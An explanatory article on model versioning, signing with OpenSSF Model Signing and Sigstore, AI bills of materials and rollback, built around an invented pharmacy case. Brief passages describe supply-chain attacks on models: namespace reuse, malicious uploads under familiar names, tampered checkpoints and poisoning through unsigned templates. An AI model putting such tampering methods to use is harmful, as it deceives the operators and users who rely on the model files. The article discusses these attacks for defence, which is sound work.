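# Identifying, signing, documenting and rolling back AI models

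## What has to be identified when an AI model is deployed

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers learned in training rather than rules a programmer wrote. Deploying a model means putting it to work for users. Developers and operators usually do this more than once, because they retrain the model, compress it, rewrite its instructions and move it to new machines. Four kinds of control help them keep track of the resulting versions. Permanent identifiers distinguish each version from the others, and cryptographic signatures show who approved it. Machine-readable inventories, called AI bills of materials, list what the version consists of. Rollback procedures return users to an earlier version when a new one causes problems.

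Identifying, signing, documenting and rolling back an AI model all depend on knowing what counts as a version, which is harder to settle than for most software. Users usually see only a name, but the files, settings and machines behind it can each change separately.

In an invented case, an online pharmacy runs a customer assistant on an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The pharmacy has trained the model further on its old support conversations. On 14 March the assistant tells a customer that she can safely take two medicines together. She follows the advice and ends up in hospital. Three weeks later an investigator has to find out which version of the assistant answered her, what the pharmacy built that version from, and which earlier version it should return to. The pharmacy's staff can tell the investigator only that their application calls a model named "support-assistant"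 and that the name hasn't changed since January.

### The parts of a deployed model

Most of any model is its weights, the numbers learned in training, which are stored in one or more files that often total tens of gigabytes. The weights and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its calculations) together determine what it computes. A configuration file describes the architecture. A tokenizer converts text into the numbered fragments, called tokens, that the model works on, and converts its output back into text. Developers usually distribute the tokenizer and the weights together because the two must share one vocabulary (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*). Chat models also need a chat template, a pattern that marks where each speaker's turn begins.

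The pharmacy may also have a file called an adapter. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specialised dataset, can change all of a model's weights, or it can leave them unchanged and produce an adapter, which is a small add-on. An adapter needs the exact base weights it was trained with. Loading it onto a different version of the base model gives unpredictable results, and Cesarano and Monperrus found no packaging tool that records or enforces the pairing.

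Everything else that shapes an answer belongs to the serving stack. It includes:

- the system prompt, which is the operator's standing instructions to the model;
- safety filters that block or rewrite answers;
- sampling settings, which control how much chance enters the choice of each word;
- routing rules that decide which model receives a request;
- the inference engine (the software that carries out the model's calculations) and the hardware under it.

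If the assistant looks up documents before it answers, the document index has to be identified too. The pharmacy could have caused the accident without changing the weights, for example by loosening a filter that used to catch questions about drug interactions.

Some of these parts are easier to inspect than others. An investigator can compare two system prompts and read what changed. Comparing two weight files shows that they differ, but not how the difference affects the model's answers. A reliable identifier therefore matters more for weights than for text, because inspection can't make up for a missing one.

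### Where a version changes and its name does not

The pharmacy's model is built on a base model that another company trained and uploaded to Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. Hugging Face has no official system of version numbers, so owners put versions into model names as they see fit, or leave them out. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues counted 148 naming conventions among 52,227 language models there (*Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, 2024). They also found that about 41% of the changes to weight files appeared in neither the version naming nor the documentation.

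Those figures are two years old, but owners still change files without changing the model's name. The security company Palo Alto Networks keeps a copy of the change history of Google's Gemma 4, which lists corrections to the chat template in May and July 2026. Copies of the model downloaded in early May and late July therefore have the same name but different files.

Conversely, a fix sometimes never reaches the repository. Many developers maintain their training code on GitHub and publish the finished model on Hugging Face. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025) compared the two sites for 325 families of models and found that changes on GitHub took about 16 days on average to appear on Hugging Face. In the most common pattern, activity on the two sites barely overlapped, and development often continued on one after it had stopped on the other. The study matched the timing of changes but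 not their content, so the real gap is probably wider.

The pharmacy then downloads the model using Hugging Face's loading function, which takes a "revision". According to the forum thread *How to properly handle model versions*, the revision defaults to "main", the repository's current state. To be sure of getting the same files again, the pharmacy has to ask for a particular commit, the identifier of one saved state.

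Suppose the pharmacy then fine-tunes the model in January and again in late February, saving the result as "support-assistant" each time. If the second save overwrites the first, the January model is lost. Repeating the same training would not recover it, because small variations in the order of calculations on graphics processors add up over millions of steps and produce different weights.

The pharmacy compresses the model before serving it. The usual method is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 16. The compressed model needs less memory and answers faster, but some of its answers change, particularly where the original was close to choosing a different one. Operators often keep the original name for the compressed copy.

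Changes in serving can affect what customers receive without altering any model file. For example, a routing rule can send customers to a different version. Results can also differ between companies serving the same model. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints (network addresses that accept requests) for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Their scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, differed by up to 9.5 points. That is only about three of the competition's thirty problems, so some of the difference may be luck, but a broader quality score also varied by 4.8 points.

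Numerical precision is one likely cause, and customers can seldom check it. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, looked at seven companies that host other developers' models and found one, Together AI, that publishes the precision at which it serves each of them. The inference engine is another. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) describes experiments that keep precision, hardware and test procedure constant and vary the engine, and it attributes some apparent traits of models to the engine. (One engine, Ollama, loaded its own converted copy of the weights, so its results mix two causes.)

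### Aliases and snapshots

Companies that sell access to models handle changes to them with two kinds of name. An alias, such as OpenAI's "gpt-4o", is a name that the provider can point at a different version. A snapshot, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", is a version name that the provider promises to keep pointing at the same model. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in software built on language models, lists calling a model by its alias alone as a fault, because weights, prompts and filters can then all change without notice.

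Operators can end up with an alias they didn't ask for. Google Cloud's *How to use model version aliases* explains that its registry automatically gives the first version of every new model the alias "default", and uses the version "default" points to when a command doesn't specify one.

A single alias can refer to many releases over time. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases in nineteen months, according to Abraham and Bucknall's reconstruction from its release notes. All nine model developers they examined offered some kind of versioned name, but only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias currently points to.

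A model's identifier does not always show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a snapshot, because the company changed its naming format between the two. Anthropic keeps the weights of each snapshot fixed, but it may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, and it warns that such updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour.

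Saying that two systems run "the same model" can mean several things. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, distinguish the family (DeepSeek), the named variant (DeepSeek-V3.2) and the checkpoint, which is the exact set of released weights. They add that what a customer uses also depends on the provider and the time of the request. The pharmacy's investigator needs to know which checkpoint and serving stack answered one customer on 14 March. A deployment record would show this, because it records which weights and serving stack answered which traffic, and when.

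Outsiders such as the investigator can, to some extent, identify a model from the assistant's behaviour. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a method that compares one-word answers to requests such as "Name a color". Forty answers were enough to pick the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials, and 92 of 96 endpoints matched the advertised model. But the method needs a running system, and the pharmacy may have replaced the one that gave the advice by the time the investigator arrives.

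### Tools from ordinary software

Software engineers have dealt with similar problems for decades, and most of the controls for AI models adapt their tools.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value called a digest. The same file always produces the same digest, and changing a single byte produces a different one. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest, so the digest reliably identifies the file's exact contents. A manifest lists each of a model's files with its digest. If the pharmacy had saved a manifest with every release, the investigator could check whether the files now on its servers are the ones from March.

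A digest alone doesn't show where a file came from, and whoever swaps the file may be able to swap the published digest too. Public-key signatures address this. The signer has two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. Signing the manifest with the private key produces a value that anyone can check with the public key but that only the holder of the private key could have created. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this on a small IBM model, which fails verification after its configuration file is deleted, even though every weight is still in place. A valid signature shows that a particular signer approved these exact files, but the training that produced them may still have been careless or sabotaged.

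Engineers list what a system contains in a software bill of materials, or SBOM. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners describe it as a "nested inventory" in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). Each entry gives a component's name, version, producer and dependencies, and since July 2026 the recommended minimum also includes its digest and licence. The list has to be machine-readable because it is so long. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems and found that it brought in 11,508 more packages. An ordinary SBOM covers such packages well, and an AI-BOM adds the models and datasets.

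The remaining tool, the canary release, limits the damage from a bad version. Engineers send a new version a small share of the traffic and compare it with the old one before sending it more. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate is 1%. Engineers can roll back, returning that traffic to the earlier version, before most users notice.

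During a canary release in a case like the pharmacy's, two versions answer customers under the same name, so the date of a conversation doesn't show which version the customer was talking to. Engineers will also catch only the faults they measure. Google's example counts error codes, which a fluent but wrong answer about medicines doesn't generate.

### Four views on where to start

An operator could adopt all of these tools, but they take time and money, and people who work on the problem disagree about which matters most.

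In one view, integrity comes first, so developers should sign a model when they train it, and everyone who later uploads, deploys or builds on it should check the signature. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) argue in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that this is essential because the team that trains a model is generally not the team that deploys it.

Others would begin with an inventory, since an operator can't replace a faulty component it doesn't know it has. The G7 governments issued voluntary guidance on software bills of materials (SBOMs) for AI in May 2026. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, says the guidance is meant to make AI systems and supply chains more transparent.

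A stricter view is that proof must start when the model is created, because nobody can reliably reconstruct a training run afterwards. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, proposes signed claims about a model's origin and every later transformation. An internet draft by Sharif would extend this chain of signed claims to each answer the model gives.

People who prioritize fast withdrawal assume that some faults will get past every check, so the harm depends on how long a bad version stays in use. Google argues for fast withdrawal in ordinary software because, without an earlier version to return to, engineers have to find and repair the fault while users are still running into it.

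These views differ on three questions. The first is whether the records each control produces would let an investigator reconstruct what happened on 14 March. The second is how fast an operator can withdraw a model once it knows that something is wrong, including copies that other companies run. The third is whether governments should require any of these controls or leave the choice to companies and their customers.

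## The case for signing models and naming them by their contents

People who put integrity first point out that nobody can tell from a model's weights whether someone has tampered with them. Mihai Maruseac leads the AI and machine learning working group at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that maintains security tools for open-source software. In a 2026 OpenSSF podcast, he said that users only find out a model is malicious when they run it.

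Models also pass between teams. Google describes a typical chain in which one team trains a large model, another fine-tunes it and a third builds it into an application, sometimes at three different companies. The teams exchange files through model hubs such as Hugging Face, and anyone who gains access to the files can change them. Maruseac said that security researchers had uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face under the name of Llama, Meta's family of models, to show that users can't rely on a familiar name. He also mentioned interns who sabotaged other interns' work by altering a checkpoint, so that training restarted from damaged weights.

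If the original developer signs a model's files, everyone further along the chain can check their copy, wherever they got it, without having to trust the hub. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, for instance, users could check their files against any signatures that developers had made before uploading. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the model between training and publication.

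Supporters also see signing as a basis for the other controls. An inventory entry, test result or rollback target is useful only if people can tell exactly which files it refers to, which they can't do from a name such as "support-assistant".

### Which identifiers stay fixed

An identifier is immutable if the files it refers to can never change. Several identifiers that developers use every day aren't immutable.

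| Identifier | Can it later refer to different files? | Who or what keeps it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Repository name | Yes | Nobody |
| Branch or tag, such as "main" or "v1.2" | Yes | Only the owner's habits |
| Commit hash | No | Git computes it from the saved files and their history |
| Container digest | No | The downloading software can recompute it from the contents |
| Package URL | Only if it leaves out an exact version | The version it contains |
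| Provider's snapshot name | Not if the provider keeps its promise | The provider |
| Digest of a model's manifest | No | Anyone with the files can recompute it |

Every repository on Hugging Face uses the version-control system Git, and Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository* covers how owners manage branches and tags and rename repositories. Some operators package models in containers, which hold software together with what it needs to run. A package URL gives a component's type, name and version in a standard one-line format. For a Hugging Face model, the version is the commit hash, so a package URL that includes it always refers to the same version of the model. The version is optional, though, and a URL without it only names the model.

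A provider's snapshot name is the hardest to check, because customers who use a model over the internet never receive its weights. They can't compute a digest, so they have to trust the provider.

Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that when an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the old name and upload a model under it. Users might notice the deletion, because downloads fail until someone takes the name. They are less likely to notice if the organisation first transferred its models to a new account, because Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one. Downloads keep working until someone registers the old name, which ends the redirect.

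Saraf and Balassiano of Palo Alto Networks tried this with abandoned names that Google's and Microsoft's cloud services still listed, and both services deployed the researchers' replacement models. Google now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment. GitHub has a partial safeguard against the same problem in ordinary software. According to GitHub's *Renaming an organization*, it permanently retires the old combination of owner and repository name if, for example, people cloned the repository more than 100 times in the week before the name change, but less popular names stay open to reuse.

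Pinning the commit hash prevents this kind of substitution. The newcomer's repository doesn't contain the old commit, so the download fails instead of delivering a different model. But pinning doesn't keep the files available. If the owner deletes the repository, the pharmacy can recover its base model only from a copy that it or someone else has kept.

### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

OpenSSF released the first stable version of its signing tool in April 2025, working with Google, NVIDIA and the AI security company HiddenLayer. In June it published the file format as a separate specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), so that programmers could build compatible tools in other languages. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one signature covers the weights, configuration and tokenizer together. Red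 Hat notes that if developers signed each file separately, users could mix signed files that don't belong together.

To sign a model, the tool:

1. hashes every file in the model's folder, for example with SHA-256, a widely used hash function;
2. lists each file's path and digest in a manifest;
3. writes the manifest as an in-toto statement, which is a standard form for claims about software files;
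4. signs the statement, and puts the statement and signature together in one envelope;
5. adds what a verifier will need, such as a public key or a certificate, and saves everything as a small file beside the model.

The tool leaves the model's files unchanged. It can also combine the digests into a single root digest, so that other documents can refer to the whole model by one value.

Developers can sign with a key they already manage, including one on a hardware security device. The working group instead recommends Sigstore, a set of free services that saves developers from guarding a key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the process. The developer, or an automated training job, proves its identity through an existing account, such as one with Google or GitHub. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that identity for about ten minutes, which is long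 enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, and the developer publishes proof of the log entry with the model. The log shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid, so users can still check the signature years later. Companies can also watch the log for signatures made by someone else in their name.

Anyone can make a valid signature in their own name, so the person checking has to know whose signature to expect. According to the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a release of OpenSSF's tool, the user enters both the expected identity and the service that verifies it. The tool checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files again and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest.

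Changing a single byte makes the check fail. SHA-256 turns "hello" into a value that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. If an intruder changes one byte of a signed weight file, the file's digest no longer matches the manifest. The intruder could update the manifest to match, but then the developer's signature would no longer match the manifest. If the intruder signed the new manifest, the signature would be valid but under a name other than the developer's.

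OpenSSF recommends checking a model at upload, deployment and reuse, and CoSAI would add a check just before the model loads from disk into memory. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) explains that an earlier check may not be enough, because another program with access to the same disk could alter the files afterward, and a restarted model server can reuse the files without checking them again.

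### How long the hashing takes

Large models take time to hash because the computer has to read every byte. At 2 GB per second, a 1 TB model takes 500 seconds, or a little over eight minutes. With sixteen streams each running at that speed, it takes about 31 seconds.

The tool gets the full benefit only if it divides the work evenly. SHA-256 processes a file in order, so several streams can't share one file unless the tool splits it into parts and gives each part its own digest. According to Red Hat, Hugging Face recommends storing weights in files of around 20 GB. A 1 TB model would then have 50 files, each taking ten seconds to hash. If the tool left the files whole, sixteen streams would need four rounds, or 40 seconds.

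Published timings suggest these speeds are realistic. An older table from Sigstore lists 1.8 seconds to verify a 14 GB model. That is nearly 8 GB per second, or about four streams at the speed in the example.

The storage also has to deliver the data fast enough. Sixteen streams at 2 GB per second need 32 GB per second, and many disks are far slower. Kliukovkin tested a cloud server whose disk could deliver about 0.13 GB per second. Downloading 140 GB took 37 minutes, and hashing the files afterwards added 20 minutes, mostly because the server had to read everything from disk again. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1%. On the same disk, a separate check of a 1 TB model would take more than two hours.

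Operators can therefore check digests during a download with almost no overhead, but repeating the check at every load may be slow. For this reason, *Sentry* (2025), which calls for integrity checks at every step from data collection to deployment, focuses on hashing.

### Compressed copies lose the link

A signature covers exact files, so it doesn't carry over when someone quantizes the model to compress it. The quantized copy has a new digest, and comparing the two digests doesn't show that one model came from the other. Many people who run open-weight models on their own computers use quantized copies, usually from someone other than the original developer.

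Whoever makes a compressed copy of a model can sign it, but the signature shows only who made the copy. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that someone who secretly altered the weights during compression could sign the result just as easily. To check whether a copy is faithful, an outsider has to repeat the compression from the original weights and compare the digests.

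Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. Two contained no usable model file. None of the other 198 recorded everything an outsider would need to repeat the compression. The original weights and calibration data (statistics that guide the compression) were available for up to 148, but no repository fully recorded how its maker had built the compression software. The build details matter because computers can round the same calculation slightly differently, which changes some of the stored weights.

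Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce compressed files from four repositories. Using only the published descriptions, they couldn't reproduce any of the four 4-bit files and matched just one of the four 8-bit files. After adding two missing details, a rounding setting in the software and a list of how precisely to store each part of the model, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on a common type of processor. Better records could therefore make many more compressed files reproducible for new models. In a separate test, turning off the rounding shortcut made two different kinds of computer produce identical files with no measurable loss of quality, but the software's developers hadn't made that setting the default by September 2026.

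OpenSSF's working group plans for the next major version of OMS to let signers state that one model is a quantized copy of another, but the group has not yet settled the format. Maruseac said that an early proposal put each claim on its own line, which would let someone remove a claim by deleting the line.

Unlike most users of compressed models, the pharmacy compressed the model itself, so it could sign both the original and the compressed version and record the two digests together.

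### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its catalogue, since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that signed models have a badge and that customers can download the signature and check it with OpenSSF's tool. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so the signature doesn't cover the period between training and publication that CoSAI worries about. Customers also download the certificate for the check from NVIDIA's site, so an intruder who controlled the site might replace the model, signature and certificate together. A careful customer would therefore keep an earlier copy of the certificate.

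Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets, has automated more of the process. Its upload software signs the model, Maruseac said, and Kaggle verifies the signature when the model arrives. Users who trust Kaggle can rely on that check, and others can repeat it.

Hugging Face lets developers sign individual commits. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) found in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* that only 20.2% of signatures on Hugging Face were sound, compared with 68.5% on Maven, a registry for Java software. They also warn that a repository can mix signed and unsigned commits, so a signature on one change doesn't cover the whole model. Their figures predate OMS. Developers can now add an OMS signature file to a Hugging Face repository, but nobody seems to have published how many do.

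Signing is uncommon in ordinary software too. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.6% of 5.9 billion commits, and only 0.02% of those signatures used certificates of the kind Sigstore issues. The 17.6% figure probably overstates how often people choose to sign, because GitHub automatically signs commits made through its website. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) excluded those commits and ones made by bots, and found that developers had correctly signed 9.65% of the rest.

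Signature checking has made less progress than signing. Google (2023) proposed that hubs display badges on signed models and that the main machine learning libraries check signatures whenever they load a model. NVIDIA's catalogue now has the badges, but in 2026 Maruseac still described checks in PyTorch and JAX, two of those libraries, as something for the future.

Operators could also check signatures in the software that serves models to users. Kliukovkin found that they still have to set this up by hand for models downloaded as loose files, the usual arrangement. He has proposed a built-in check for KServe, a widely used open-source serving system, and its developers were still reviewing the proposal when he wrote. An optional add-on from Sigstore can already verify OMS signatures on some systems, but it doesn't monitor the download itself.

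### Objections

If the pharmacy records the base model's digest in January and compares it at every download, it will notice any later change without needing a signature. Some engineers think this is enough. Nesbitt (2026) replies in *Signing is for the bad days* that the digest can't show whether the files were right in the first place. If the pharmacy's first copy was malicious, the same malicious model would pass the check every time. This reply is strongest for files that come from someone else. For a model that the pharmacy trained itself, a manifest saved at the end of training and stored where nobody can alter it would give much of the same protection as a signature.

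A more serious objection is that an approved model may still be dangerous. In the SolarWinds attack on business software, which came to light in 2020, customers installed malicious updates with the supplier's valid signature. Pearcy (2025), writing for HiddenLayer, which sells a model scanner, argues in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* that users need both scanning and signing. A scan can find malicious code in the files, and a signature shows that the files now in use are the ones that passed the scan. But scanning won't reliably reveal harmful behaviour that comes from the weights.

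A signature can still narrow an investigation. If the pharmacy could show that the model it used on 14 March matched the one its team had signed, the investigator could rule out tampering with the files after signing. The cause would then have to be in the model the team approved or in the serving stack.

Signing works only if the signature covers all the files that affect the model's answers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates that succeeds when the developer has signed only the weights. Signing the complete release and verifying it when the model runs would stop the attack, but developers on open hubs rarely do this because they expect to keep editing templates and configuration files.

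Critics also say that nobody gains from signatures if the software that loads models doesn't check them. The check also has to reject unsigned models, because an intruder can delete the signature file. So few models are signed that an operator enforcing this rule everywhere would have to give up most of the models on public hubs. A company can enforce it sooner for models it has built or approved itself, since it can sign all of them. Kliukovkin accepts that strict checking lets someone who tampers with the stored files stop the service from starting, though not make it run the wrong model. Signatures that aren't checked at loading still have some value, because an investigator can verify them after an accident if the operator has kept the files.

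Someone who steals a key or password can produce signatures that look the same as the owner's. Some software registries sign whatever their users upload, and *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) notes that a release uploaded with a stolen access token gets the same signature as a genuine one. Attestations, which record how each release was built, can help. After intruders compromised the AI software project Ultralytics in December 2024, investigators could separate two batches of malicious releases because only the first had attestations. However, the attestations on that first batch were valid, because the malicious releases had come through the project's own release process.

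Sigstore's certificates last ten minutes, so a thief who steals a login token should be able to sign only briefly, and the signature will appear in a public log. This protection depends on Sigstore's own software. *No, not RSA-2048*, a December 2026 report from the software security company Chainguard, describes a flaw that let someone with a single stolen token keep signing indefinitely. Chainguard reported it on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day. OpenSSF's signing tool is built on Sigstore's Python library, one of the programs involved, so people who verify models need to install the update.

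A developer may also need to revoke a signature because someone stole the key or because the signed model turned out to be dangerous. Revoking a long-lived key casts doubt on every model signed with it, so the developer may have to sign the good ones again. With Sigstore, the certificate has already expired by then, so revoking it would have no effect, and the signature on the dangerous model stays valid.

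Someone who controls the storage could replace the current model with an older signed version that the developer has withdrawn. Operators can't just reject all old signatures, because they need older versions when they roll back. Kliukovkin's proposal would check the signer's identity, the model's name and, where possible, its version, but it is still an open question how to make sure a version is current.

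Digests offer a more precise way to block a model. A developer could publish the digests of withdrawn models, and operators could refuse to load any file whose digest is on the list. This would catch copies renamed or uploaded elsewhere, but it would miss quantized and fine-tuned versions, which have different digests. For example, if the developer of the pharmacy's base model withdrew it, the list would not include the digest of "support-assistant", so the pharmacy would have to know which base model its assistant came from.

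## The case for an inventory of what a model is made of

With an inventory, the pharmacy could look up which base model its assistant came from, which it can't learn from a signature. A company with forty signed models could show that nobody had tampered with any of them and still not know which ones share a base model.

The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 governments and OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, want operators to be able to trace such connections. Suppose the pharmacy discovers in April that some of its old support conversations contain wrong advice about combining medicines. Any model trained on them may repeat it. The signatures on those models are still valid, and nobody can tell from the weights which conversations a model was trained on. An inventory would let staff look up the dataset and get a list of models to withdraw, instead of searching old training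 scripts and asking colleagues what they remember.

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, says in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) that an inventory shortens the response to vulnerabilities and security breaches. CISA says much the same about ordinary software. When someone reports a vulnerable component, an organisation can search its inventories for it instead of inspecting every system. Neither agency gives figures for the time saved.

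An ordinary SBOM might not help the pharmacy, though. CISA's guidance lets an SBOM leave out files that aren't code, which include weights and datasets. The pharmacy could therefore follow the guidance by listing every software library around its model without listing the model itself. Separate guidance, which CISA wrote with its G7 partners, covers the extra information that AI systems need.

### What the G7 agencies recommend

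The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group outlined the idea in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and published the details in May 2026 as *Software Bill of Materials for AI: Minimum Elements*. Italian and German agencies led the work. The second document lists 50 pieces of information, called elements, that an inventory should contain, and groups them into seven clusters.

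| Cluster | Elements | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The inventory itself: its author, the author's signature, its version, date and format, the tool that produced it, the stage at which the author produced it, and how the components depend on each other |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole system's name, producer, version and date, its components, how data moves between them, what happens to users' data, the types of input and output, and the intended application |
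| Models | 13 | Each model's name, identifier, version, date, producer and description, its digest and the hash function used, its architecture, inputs and outputs, training methods and licence, and links to further documents |
| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's name, identifier, digest, description, contents, origin, statistics, sensitivity and licence, and the software or datasets it depends on |
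| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, and a link to an inventory of the hardware |
| Security | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, the producer's security contact file, and a link to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Results of security tests, and operating figures such as uptime and response time |

All ten metadata elements are among the 17 fields that CISA and its partners recommend for any software. The additions mostly concern models and datasets.

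The digests matter most for linking an inventory to real files. The definition of a model's digest refers to an "executable component", which suits ordinary programs better than weights, but the accompanying example makes clear that the term includes weights. Datasets have their own digest, so an investigator with a copy of the pharmacy's conversations could check whether they were the ones listed in the inventory.

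None of the 50 elements is devoted to the base model. An author can mention it in the model's description, which should cover the model's "lineage", or record it as a dependency, since the metadata cluster can show that one component is largely derived from another. Software can search a structured dependency far more reliably than a description, so the choice affects how useful the inventory is.

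There is also no dedicated element for the system prompt or for the precision at which an operator serves the weights. The security cluster does cover safety filters. If the pharmacy had a filter for questions about drug interactions, a careful inventory would list it, but perhaps not how strict it was on a given day.

The working group calls the list a minimum. It considered adding an element for how much a system can decide on its own, which would help people judge the damage a compromised AI agent could do, but left it out because countries may handle this differently. It also warns that an inventory does little for security unless operators connect it to tools that compare its entries with newly reported vulnerabilities.

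### How CycloneDX and SPDX describe a model

The G7 group leaves the choice of file format open. CISA names two widely used formats, OWASP's CycloneDX and the Linux Foundation's SPDX. Both began as formats for ordinary software and now also cover models and datasets.

| What the inventory records | CycloneDX | SPDX 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A model | A component of type "machine-learning-model" | An "AIPackage" |
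| A dataset | A component of type "data" | A "DatasetPackage" |
| The data a model learned from | A "datasets" list in the model's entry | A "trainedOn" relationship |
| The model it came from | An "ancestors" list in the model's entry | A "descendantOf" relationship |

OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, recommends identifying a model by its package URL, including the commit hash. If a repository holds several compressed versions of one model, each file can have its own package URL. The inventory's ancestors list records the models from which a model was derived, whether through fine-tuning, quantization, adapters or conversion to another file format. Each ancestor may have its own inventory, so a reader can trace a model's origins across different companies' records.

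An inventory can describe a dataset inside the model's entry or in a separate entry linked to the model's. OWASP prefers separate entries for most security purposes because they can hold the dataset's origin and history. Separate entries also make searching easier, since every model trained on a dataset can be linked to the same entry.

CycloneDX doesn't require exact identifiers, and its own examples leave them out. The guide's fine-tuning example names Meta's Llama 3.2 3B Instruct as the ancestor but omits the commit. The example in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* gives a version number for the base model and a web address for the training data, but no digest for either. A company that copied these examples would name the right models without identifying the exact files.

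SPDX stores relationships as separate entries, so the inventory forms a network that software can follow in any direction. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes the open process through which contributors added 36 fields for AI and datasets. In a short example from the SPDX AI Working Group, the entry for a model that classifies the sentiment of text includes its version, download address, training settings, accuracy and electricity use. SPDX also uses a separate "testedOn" relationship to distinguish test data from training data. This distinction matters when a dataset turns out to be faulty, because bad training data may have changed the model, while bad test data only casts doubt on its scores.

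SPDX's *AI* profile requires each model to have exactly one "declared" licence and one "concluded" licence. The declared licence is the one stated with the model, and the concluded licence is the one the inventory's author believes applies. They can differ, for example when someone fine-tunes a model whose licence forbids commercial use and publishes the result under a more permissive one.

In January 2026, SPDX released a first candidate for version 3.1, intended for testing, which adds hardware, services and safety records. Bennet (2026) reports in *What's new in SPDX 3.1* that the number of relationship types has risen from 59 to 76. More types allow finer distinctions, but they also give authors more ways to describe the same connection, which makes their inventories harder to search together.

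### A sample record and two searches

This is a shortened CycloneDX record for the model the pharmacy fine-tuned in February. The names are invented, and the digests and commit hash are cut to four characters.

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "version": 1,
  "metadata": {
    "component": {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "support-assistant",
      "version": "2026-02-26",
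      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9b1f..." }],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [{
          "type": "machine-learning-model",
          "name": "base-8b",
          "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-lab/base-8b@4e7d..."
        }]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "datasets": [{ "ref": "conversations-2" }]
        }
      }
    }
  },
  "components": [{
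    "type": "data",
    "bom-ref": "conversations-2",
    "name": "support-conversations",
    "version": "2",
    "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "71d0..." }]
  }]
}
```

The first digest, 9b1f, is the root digest from OpenSSF's signing tool. It ties the record to the exact files the team signed. The ancestor entry identifies the base model and its exact commit. The "ref" line points to the dataset's entry at the bottom, which has its own digest.

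One record is of limited use, but suppose the pharmacy keeps one for each of its five models:

| Model | Direct ancestor | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, January | base-8b at commit 4e7d | Conversations, version 1 |
| Assistant, February | base-8b at commit 4e7d | Conversations, version 2 |
| Assistant, February, compressed | Assistant, February | None |
| Complaint sorter | small-1b at commit a902 | Conversations, version 2 |
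| Leaflet summariser | base-8b at commit d816 | Medicine leaflets |

The staff trace the wrong advice to version 2 of the conversations and want to know which models descend from it. They search for the dataset's digest and find the February assistant and the complaint sorter. They then have to search for any model whose entry lists one of those two as an ancestor, which adds the compressed assistant, and repeat this step until they find no more models, for a total of three. If they had searched only the training data column, they would have missed the compressed assistant, which is the only version of the February model that the pharmacy serves to customers.

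Suppose the developer of base-8b announces a fault in the version saved at commit 4e7d. The pharmacy searches its records for that commit and finds both uncompressed assistants, then finds the compressed one by following the recorded ancestors. The leaflet summariser uses the same base model at a different commit, so it isn't among the results. If the records gave only the name "base-8b", the search would also return the summariser, and the staff couldn't tell whether it was affected.

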